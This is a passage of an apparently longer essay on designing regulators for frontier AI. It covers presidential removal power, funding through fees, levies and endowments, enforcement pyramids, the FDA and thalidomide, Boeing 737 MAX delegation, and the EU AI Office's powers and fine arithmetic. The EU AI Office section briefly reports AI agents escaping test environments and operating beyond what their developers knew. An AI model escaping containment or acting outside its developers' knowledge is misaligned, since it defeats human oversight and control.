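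For an agency that enforces rules, the Congressional Research Service suggests several substitutes. The Senate could refuse to confirm unsuitable nominees. Congress could also require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority of votes.

Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act and may have no more than three members from one party. The three members from the president's party cannot pass a decision alone, and if he dismisses the other two, the commission cannot act at all. The president can therefore block decisions, but the rule makes it harder for him to get the ones he wants unless he can find a nominal member of the other party who agrees with him.

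The effect of a standstill depends on the rest of the AI law. If developers need a licence before releasing a model, none can get one. If they may release models until the commission objects, they can continue without supervision, and a president who wants weak oversight need only dismiss two commissioners. A standstill can be accidental or deliberate. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox.

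| Device for an agency that enforces rules | Position after the ruling | What a president could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Almost certainly unavailable | Dismiss members over policy |
| Fixed terms | Available as an upper limit | End a term early |
| Party balance | The Court did not rule on it directly | Dismiss every member from the other party |
| Senate confirmation | Available | Leave seats empty |
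| Quorum or extra votes | Available | Stop the agency from acting |
| Separate statute | Available | Neglect the agency, but not abolish it alone |
| Published reasons and hearings | Available | Appoint people who share his views and can defend them in court |

### Accountability without presidential control

The main argument against independence is that voters have nobody to punish for an independent agency's mistakes. Roberts argued that when one president controls the agencies, people know whom to blame and can vote him out. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepts that presidents appoint the leaders of independent agencies, Congress controls their budgets and courts review their decisions. But it considers these controls too remote and incomplete.

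Independence can also protect an official who is too close to industry. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with close ties to lumber companies in the north-west, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. The law meant to keep politics out of the FTC made it harder for Roosevelt to remove Humphrey. Small agencies also risk neglect, because a president has more than a thousand senior posts to fill and may leave a minor commission short of members for years without anyone important noticing.

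Defenders of independence reply that there are other ways to hold officials to account. An American agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments, answer the important ones and give its reasons. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. Congressional committees can question commissioners in public. These procedures leave a public record, unlike a president's private telephone call to an agency head. Sotomayor added that the FTC was never free of presidential influence, since presidents named its chair and influenced its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next.

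This reply is stronger for a regulator that does too much than for one that does too little. A company can challenge a fine and usually has the lawyers to do it. If the regulator never inspects the company, there is no decision to challenge, and since 1985 American courts have generally declined to review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. An AI regulator that ignored a worrying test result could escape review in the same way. A legislature could close part of this gap by making the regulator publish its reasons whenever it lets a developer release a model that failed a safety test.

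## Who pays for the regulator

A president who cannot dismiss the head of a regulator may still be able to cut the agency's funding. Carrigan and Poole report that many scholars think a regulator's own source of income protects its independence better than any limit on dismissing its head. But that income usually comes from the industry it regulates. After the 2008 financial crisis and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, American commentators blamed lax regulation partly on fees from the regulated firms.

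There are four main ways to fund a regulator. An annual appropriation is money the legislature approves each year. A fee per service is a charge for a particular task, such as reviewing a drug application. A levy is a compulsory charge on every firm in the industry, whether or not it requests a service. An endowment is a sum that donors give once and trustees invest, and the returns fund the regulator. Many agencies combine two or more of these.

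| Source | Who can cut it | What it encourages | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, every year | Work that budget committees notice | Neglect in quiet years, or cuts after an unpopular case |
| Fee per service | Firms that apply less often; the legislature, if the fee law expires | Quick handling of applications | Work that nobody applies for goes short |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature; a large payer that leaves the market | Steady supervision | A few payers supply most of the budget |
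| Endowment | Nobody, though investments can lose value | Whatever the trustees value | The money runs short, or the body drifts and nobody can correct it |

Appropriations can influence an agency even when they cover its operating needs, because when a cut follows a controversial case, staff learn what the committee dislikes. Funding can also fall short through inattention. Critics of the Securities and Exchange Commission's funding say that presidents and Congress neglected its budget until it could not do its job properly.

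Congress tried to avoid both problems at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve, originally up to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. But a protected source of money is of little use if the person entitled to draw on it doesn't want to. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, requested nothing for the next quarter and said the bureau had enough in reserve. Congress lowered the ceiling to 6.5 per cent that July.

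### Drug fees in exchange for deadlines

In the 1980s, drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to review new medicines. The agency said it had too few reviewers. Under a 1992 law, companies began to pay fees for reviews. In return, the FDA hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines.

In 1997, Congress shortened the deadline for standard drug reviews to 10 months and kept the deadline for priority drugs at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promised to meet these deadlines for 90 per cent of applications. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

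A company owes the fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. The company also cannot ask another agency for permission to sell in the United States. Companies do have leverage as a group, because the fee law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry. By 2008 fees covered about half of what the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, so it could not easily have done without them.

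No law forces the FDA to decide on time. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks its deadlines work because the agency cares about its reputation. The deadlines call only for a decision, not an approval, and a reviewer who runs out of time can ask the company for more data. Only evidence can settle whether reviewers under pressure approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned.

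The fees also affected what the FDA neglected. For the first ten years, the law let the agency spend them on reviewing applications but not on monitoring drugs already on sale, work it already tended to neglect.

### Are drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied this in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They collected approval times for every new molecular entity (a drug whose active ingredient is new to the market) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14 per cent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

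The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. He added that the differences between the two sets of data were not small.

Carpenter replied with a letter to the journal, a 151-page memo and his raw data. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had also missed many. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

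These percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A gap that size would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on how the researchers classified a few drugs. If five of the 13 did not belong there, the percentages would be 9 and 5, a gap that chance could easily produce. Carpenter and Throckmorton also seem to have sorted the drugs differently, since Carpenter counted only 28 per cent of his sample as near a deadline, while Throckmorton put most approvals there.

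Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that decisions pile up before deadlines, and they again linked the timing to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study) replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear data errors.

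Both sides accept that decisions bunch before deadlines, but the effect on safety remains uncertain. The drugs approved just before a deadline may be the ones that were hardest to review, in which case they would have caused more trouble under any timetable. Any harm from rushed decisions also has to be weighed against the benefit to patients who got useful drugs more than a year earlier. If the effect is real, it comes from the deadlines rather than the fees. Congress could have set the same deadlines for taxpayer-funded reviewers, or charged companies fees without promising them a decision date.

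### Can the firm take its fee elsewhere?

Credit ratings are the standard example of an evaluator's judgement being corrupted by whoever pays for it. Since the 1970s, a company that issues a bond has usually paid an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate it. The issuer can sound out several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view.

A strict rating costs the agency, in expected income, its fee multiplied by the resulting drop in the probability that the client returns. Suppose the fee is $1 million and a client returns 90 per cent of the time after a lenient rating but 60 per cent after a strict one. Each strict rating then costs the agency $300,000 in expected business. A competing agency has the same incentive, and can win the client by being slightly more lenient.

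With a compulsory levy, the firm pays the same regulator whether the decision is harsh or lenient, so the two values of *q* are equal and the cost of strictness is zero. A levy therefore does not make regulators compete for clients, even though the industry pays for everything. The regulator may still be lenient because its staff admire the industry or hope to work there.

Moody's later downgraded most of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. This fits the argument that rating agencies favour the issuers who pay them, though the agencies had also badly misjudged house prices, as had analysts with no clients to please. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own safety auditor is in the same position as a bond issuer that chooses and pays its rating agency.

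American banks fall somewhere between the bond issuer and the firm under a levy. A bank must have a supervisor, and many supervisors are funded by fees that rise with a bank's size. But a bank can change supervisors by switching between a national and a state charter. Until 2011 some could also choose the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to that office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which it also supervised, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008.

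Those cases are suggestive, but large banks differ from small ones in many ways besides their fees. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela (2014) addressed this by using kinks in the fee schedules, the asset sizes at which the charge on each extra dollar of assets changes. Banks just above and just below a kink should otherwise be much alike. Kisin and Manela concluded that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees.

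This is the most direct evidence that fees themselves matter, but the method is most informative about banks close to a kink. It also cannot easily separate a regulator's general dependence on fees from its fear that a particular bank will leave, and a levy would remove only that fear. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* cites a 2017 version of the paper, which had not yet appeared in a journal.

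*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state supervisors in the US, who by law take turns examining certain banks at fixed intervals under the same rules. The federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. The rotation makes this good evidence that supervisors differ in strictness, but it does not show that fees are the reason. State officials may also worry more about local jobs, or have fewer staff to find problems.

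Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence that fees from industry cause regulatory capture. They point out that the Minerals Management Service's fees came from offshore leases that were not yet producing, so the agency stood to gain by refusing permission to drill.

### A levy on five AI developers

A levy on frontier developers would remove competition for clients, but only a few companies would have to pay it. Suppose five developers together earn $100 billion a year in one country, and a new regulator there charges them 0.1 per cent of that revenue. The largest earns half the total, so it supplies half of the regulator's $100 million budget. The last two columns of the table show what happens if that company leaves the country, first if the rate stays at 0.1 per cent and then if the total stays at $100 million.

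| Developer | Pays now | After A leaves, rate fixed | After A leaves, total fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | 0 | 0 |
| B | $25m | $25m | $50m |
| C | $15m | $15m | $30m |
| D | $6m | $6m | $12m |
| E | $4m | $4m | $8m |
| Budget | $100m | $50m | $100m |

Company A would be unlikely to give up $50 billion in sales to avoid a $50 million charge. But it might leave over a rule that threatened its main product, and under the fixed rate the regulator would then lose half its budget because of its own rule. Even if A stayed, a fixed rate would make the regulator's income depend on sales of the products it is supposed to restrain. If it banned A's best model for a year, its income would fall along with A's.

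Fixing the total removes that stake, but if A left, the other four would have to pay twice as much. B might welcome the loss of a rival, while D and E could struggle to pay and press the government to keep A in the country.

The legislature could cap any one company's share, but with five payers the largest share can't be below 20 per cent. A cap of 30 per cent would cut A's bill to $30 million, and dividing the difference among the others in proportion to revenue would raise E's from $4 million to $6.4 million. A reserve seems more useful. If A left under the fixed rate, a reserve of $100 million would let the regulator run at full strength for two years, giving the legislature time to find other money. If the payments were voluntary, A could stop them by sending a letter and still sell its models, so its threat to withdraw would be believable in every dispute.

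### An endowment for AI governance

An endowment removes the threat that funders will withdraw their money. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes one for a research institution with about fourteen resident scholars. Its work would include judging whether AI developers' safety frameworks actually constrain what the developers do, and analysing failures after they happen. The institution would not be a regulator and would not need access to developers' models.

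Frontier developers could fund a $250 million endowment, which Wallsten expects to support spending of about $12 million a year indefinitely. The gift would be irrevocable, and donors would have no board seats or veto. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and public rules would cover conflicts of interest.

Wallsten argues that ongoing corporate funding gives companies permanent leverage, and that an endowment would end that leverage from the first day. But he proposes starting with a smaller commitment from two or three developers and one or two foundations, then raising the endowment during the first two years of operation, using early research to impress possible donors. The institution would therefore choose its director, first scholars and first questions while donors still held most of its future money. Wallsten himself warns that founders have the most influence over an institution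 when it is created. Collecting the whole endowment before hiring anyone would avoid this problem, but donors would then be funding an institution they had never seen work.

An irrevocable gift also protects only the money already given. Wallsten cites the $280 million trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta paid in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, so for part of that time the board depended on a further gift from the company it was judging. The proposed institution plans to fund itself from investment returns instead. Spending $12 million a year from a $250 million fund takes 4.8 per cent of it, so if prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the investments must earn nearly 8 per cent for the fund to keep its real value. After a long run of poor returns, the trustees would have to ask the donors for more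 money.

Endowing a body that tests AI systems would be expensive. At the same rate of spending, an institute that needed $100 million a year would require an endowment of about $2.1 billion. An endowment would not free a regulator from politics either, because the legislature could still change its powers or abolish it.

Money that nobody can withdraw also removes an easy way to correct a body that has stopped being useful. Wallsten expects the institution to be tempted by questions that are easy to study but matter less. He wants outside reviewers with no stake in its survival, and says the design should be revised or abandoned if the institution's research has not informed any government or company decision after five years. The trustees would have to act on that verdict, and abandoning the design would mean closing an institution that still had its $250 million.

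## Powers, access to information and delegated checks

Even a regulator with secure funding depends on companies for most of what it knows about their products. Its powers affect what its staff do when a company doesn't want to answer. Suppose an official testing an AI model asks the developer for its own test results, and the developer stalls. If she has no power to compel an answer, as at most AI safety institutes, the developer loses little by stalling, and she might lose access to the next model if she complains. Over time she learns to ask for what the company is likely to give. But if the model cannot go on sale until she approves it, each week of stalling costs the company money, and she learns to hold out for better evidence.

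Officials who are used to asking companies for cooperation may stay deferential even after a new law lets them insist on it. Those who are used to refusing approval may demand tests that delay a good product without making it safer. Most regulators also have some powers between asking and refusing, and they have to decide which to use first.

### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known advice on this comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They arrange a regulator's measures as a pyramid, with mild measures for frequent use at the base and severe ones for rare use at the top. One version runs as follows:

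1. An inspector explains the fault and tries to persuade the company to fix it.
2. If the company does nothing, the regulator sends a formal warning.
3. The regulator imposes a fine.
4. Prosecutors bring criminal charges.
5. The regulator suspends the company's licence.
6. The regulator revokes the licence.

In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, the regulator starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures when a company refuses to cooperate, and eases off when it complies. An inspector can't tell at the start whether a company is willing to comply. If she punishes a willing company for an honest mistake, it may hide the next one, but a company that weighs the cost of complying will ignore her if she only ever persuades. Starting gently and then escalating lets her treat each company according to how it responds. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that having severe powers in reserve would let an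 agency do more of its work by persuasion, because companies would know what could follow.

A regulator's powers deter companies only if companies believe it would use them. Suppose losing its licence would cost a company €10 billion, but the company puts the chance of this at one in a thousand because so many customers depend on its product. The threat then has an expected cost of €10 million. An even chance of a €60 million fine has an expected cost of €30 million, so the much smaller penalty deters more. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency whose only penalty is closing a company down will usually do nothing, so it also needs milder penalties that it can use.

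Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised a different objection in 2008. Where one violation could cause a catastrophe, it may be too risky for a regulator to start with a friendly talk. The pyramid also depends on staff being able to tell whether a company is cooperating, and a company that hides its faults well will look cooperative.

### The Food and Drug Administration and thalidomide

The FDA routinely uses a severe power, since no company may market a new drug without its approval. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls this control of market entry the agency's "big stick". The institute notes that a fine can be just another budget item for the largest AI companies, and that the equivalent controls on market entry for AI are haphazard.

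The FDA's power was once much weaker. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. She and her colleagues found the safety evidence thin and told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days.

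Merrell kept resubmitting the application, contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. In February 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug, and she later asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

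Some thalidomide reached Americans despite Kelsey's refusal to approve it. Merrell had already given the tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, over which the FDA had little control, and the agency later counted 17 affected births in the United States. After a newspaper told Kelsey's story in July 1962, President Kennedy gave her a medal, and in October Congress passed a stronger law. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, the FDA gained control over trials, and new drugs could no longer be sold without its explicit approval.

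In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argued that Kelsey was less of an exception than the popular story suggests. FDA reviewers had already begun asking whether drugs worked during the 1950s, although the law mentioned only safety, so the 1962 law partly formalised what they were already doing. The agency's new fame then made its refusals harder to fight. Companies began to anticipate what reviewers would want and brought better evidence, reviewers became more expert by examining it, and the agency's reputation grew further.

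The legal power to require safety evidence was not enough on its own. Canada, like the United States, required companies to submit this evidence before selling a new drug, but Canadian officials let thalidomide go on sale in 1961, while the US regulator did not approve it. The difference seems to have come from the evidence reviewers expected, though with only two countries to compare, luck in who received the file could also explain it.

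Approval power can also make staff too cautious, because the public blames a reviewer for a harmful drug she approved but rarely for a useful one she delayed. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market by more than half. Complaints about slow reviews later led to the deadlines that came with user fees.

### Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator

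A regulator that must approve a product needs enough experts to examine it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner design and has long delegated part of the work to engineers employed by the manufacturers. For decades the FAA appointed these engineers, and they reported to it. In 2009 Boeing adopted an arrangement under which it chose and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

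Boeing would write a certification plan for a part of the aircraft, listing the safety rules the part had to meet and the tests that would show it did. The FAA then decided whether to judge the results itself or delegate the decision to a Boeing employee, who would examine the evidence and sign on the FAA's behalf that the part complied. That employee's salary and promotion still depended on Boeing. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans by November 2016.

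The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In the original design it acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail about four times as far, and a false reading from a single sensor could set it off. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

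A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge whether the delegation was adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the checks. In 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, a delay he considered catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result but did not tell the agency.

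A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical in January 2020. It judged the certification system effective and advised keeping delegation. This view has some merit, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft in more detail than any outsider could, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system. But the FAA chose what to delegate when MCAS looked minor, and it did not learn enough about the later change to MCAS to reconsider. Even a conscientious Boeing engineer could have checked her own part correctly and missed a danger in the overall design.

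Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. Under the new law, the FAA must approve each company employee who acts for it and assign them an FAA adviser. Companies must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers who interfere with the checks face fines. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019.

The pressure continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build. The next month, experts appointed under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's reforms had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against employees acting for the FAA. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, a small fraction of the price of one airliner. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the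 FAA to sign off a MAX that did not meet standards so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule. That same month, the FAA let Boeing resume the final certification of some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. It had renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in June 2025, so Boeing employees were still acting on its behalf in 2026.

Stein and colleagues class aviation as an industry in which public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging evidence. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that public bodies can still have little involvement in checking a particular component. For AI, Stein and colleagues would let private auditors, under public oversight, check matters such as a company's management and security.

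Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose a bigger role for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, written while Jack Clark worked at OpenAI. A government would set the safety results it wanted and require each developer to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Unlike Boeing's checkers, these regulators would not be employees of the company they oversee. But they would compete for developers' business, which gives them an incentive to be lenient, as it did credit rating agencies. The paper treats both the Boeing 737 MAX and the rating agencies as warnings, and relies on the government to police the private regulators. The government would need its own experts to do this.

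### The EU AI Office: staff and leadership

The EU AI Office is the main test of legal powers over AI developers so far. According to the OECD, the European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act came into force. The office is part of a Commission department rather than an independent agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, speaks for it in public, and the Commission itself imposes fines.

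The European Commission lists six units in its AI Office. One handles AI safety and another handles regulation and compliance. The other four work on robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for the public good. The office therefore both promotes and regulates AI, though in separate units, and its leaders have to divide their attention between the two roles.

The AI Safety unit, also known as A3, supervises the most capable models. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in this unit, as reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Press counts in late July were slightly lower, at 36 in Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 in a report by tportal, a Croatian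 news site. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Stein and colleagues estimated that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

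The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. In June 2024, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that this post and the chief scientific adviser's were vacant, with announcements expected in the summer at the earliest. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the office, ran the unit in the meantime. The Commission did not choose a permanent head, Matthieu Delescluse, until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in digital policy, including mobile roaming charges, but according to tportal he had not worked directly on AI safety.

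The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty even longer. The Centre for Future Generations warned that without a well-qualified adviser the office would struggle to attract other scientists. The Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as enforcement began, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. By then the Commission had also named a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the office, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

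Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave several reasons for the delays. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Hiring took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the Commission was under pressure to balance nationalities. The unit still attracted some strong technical people, including one from Google and one from Britain's institute. The missing managers may have mattered more than one would expect from these numbers, because the unit was forming its working habits during those 18 months.

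### Its powers and first actions

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It now has most of the powers in an enforcement pyramid, which escalate from mild to severe.

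| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use on the most capable models by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal talks | Ask developers how they comply | Regular |
| Request for information | Demand documents, with fines for false answers | August and November 2026 |
| Evaluation | Obtain access to a model and test it | None |
| Corrective order | Require measures that reduce a risk | None |
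| Market order | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The Act doesn't require the Commission to take these steps in order. It also gives the Commission no pre-market approval power like the FDA's, so a developer may release a model without waiting for approval, and the model stays on sale if officials are slow to act.

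In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the office's approach in the year before August "very cooperative". He dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked leading developers about security, outside testing, and how they monitored models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

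The European Commission's tone hardened in September after AI agents had escaped from their test environments in several incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself.

On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said that developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office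 also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders that month to use every enforcement step, up to removing models from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The office's requests for information so far don't show whether its new powers have changed its habits, because a timid regulator and one following the pyramid would both start by asking questions. How the office responds to an incomplete answer will be a better test.

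### Would a fine of 3 per cent deter an early release?

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with more than €500 million in turnover, the limit is the 3 per cent, which equals about 11 days of sales.

A hypothetical developer has a turnover of €50 billion, so the largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. Releasing a model eight weeks early, without the safety tests the law requires, would earn it an extra €80 million a week, or €640 million in all. If it cares only about money and expects the maximum fine, it will release early when the chance of punishment is below about 43 per cent, because the expected penalty is then less than €640 million.

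Suppose the AI Office detects 70 per cent of such breaches and can prove 70 per cent of those it detects, and the Commission fines the company in 60 per cent of the proven cases. The chance of a fine is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 per cent. If more and better technical staff raised both detection and proof to 90 per cent, the chance would rise to about 49 per cent. The last row of the table adds a 10 per cent chance that the Commission takes the model off the EU market, which would cost the company €3 billion.

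| Case | Expected penalty | Expected profit from releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| 29% chance of the maximum fine | €441m | €199m |
| 49% chance of the maximum fine | €729m | –€89m |
| 49% chance of a €500m fine | €243m | €397m |
| 29% chance of the maximum fine, plus 10% chance of losing the EU market | €741m | –€101m |

The third case may be the most realistic. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. This was well under 1 per cent of its parent company's yearly turnover, although the Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent. In the example, even a certain fine of €500 million would not deter the developer, because the early release earns more.

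The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and managers' own concern for safety, all of which make an early release less attractive. A market ban would add a much larger loss, but companies and hospitals in Europe might by then depend on the model. If the developer thought this dependence cut the chance of a ban from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected penalty in the last row would fall to €471 million, and releasing early would pay again.

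## How leaders change what staff do

Staff may start using a regulator's legal powers differently within weeks of a new head arriving, even though the powers themselves stay the same. The head decides which numbers to look at, whom to promote, which cases to back and how to treat people who disagree. Schein counted choices like these among the main ways leaders pass their assumptions on to a group.

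Suppose a new head takes over the agency whose inspector ticked "resolved on site" beside an overdue valve. Every month she asks for a list of faults still open after 30 days, whereas her predecessor asked how many inspections each office had completed. She promotes an inspector who completed few inspections because he spent three months on one difficult plant. When a plant manager calls to complain about a violation notice, she backs the inspector who wrote it. When an engineer says in a meeting that the agency's standard test misses a kind of corrosion, she asks to see his evidence. Inspectors who still trust operators will now write more notices because handling faults informally has become bad for their careers, though the next head could reverse all of these changes just as quickly.

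Leaders can sometimes change what staff do just by stating a preference. Janet Dhillon, who became chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in 2019, said in her list of priorities that litigation was "truly a last resort". According to The Nation's *The Trump Administration Gutted the EEOC*, a law firm representing the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed this as a sign that the agency would sue less.

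### Lawsuits at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission

The EEOC enforces laws against job discrimination, partly by suing employers, and its general counsel runs the lawsuits. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan gave that post to Michael Connolly, whose pro-industry views clashed with the agency's culture. According to Carrigan and Poole, a 1991 study by the political scientists B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman found that the agency's litigation fell almost immediately after Connolly arrived and rose just as abruptly when he left.

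The rise in lawsuits is better evidence of Connolly's influence than the fall. Reagan's election changed many things, any of which could have reduced the number, but Reagan was still president when Connolly left. The speed of the rise also suggests that staff had not changed their view of the job. Lawyers who had come to share Connolly's sympathy for employers would probably not have gone back to suing them so soon. Some of the rise may have been cases that staff had held back because they expected him to reject them, but that would also mean they still wanted to sue.

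Wood and Waterman studied seven federal agencies and found that all of them responded to political pressure, and that appointments mattered more than budgets or new laws. But staff can resist this pressure. In a 1988 study of clean-air enforcement, Wood found that Reagan's attack on the Environmental Protection Agency reduced regulation only for a while, according to the notes in Wikisum's *Wood*.

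### Political appointees and career officials

A head who can redirect an agency may still manage it badly. *Political Appointees and the Competence of Federal Program Management* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2006) compared the first 234 US programmes to receive PART scores. On a 100-point scale, programmes in bureaus headed by Senate-confirmed appointees scored almost 10 points lower than the others, after controls for programme type, department and the politics at the time Congress created the programme. They did worse on planning, management and results, but not on purpose and design.

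Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, extended the comparison to 614 programmes and collected the biographies of the bureau chiefs who ran them.

| Averages for bureau chiefs | Career official | Appointee without Senate confirmation | Senate-confirmed appointee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PART score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |
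| Months in the post | 38 | 17 | 20 |
| Budget of a graded programme | $0.4bn | $1.3bn | $2.2bn |

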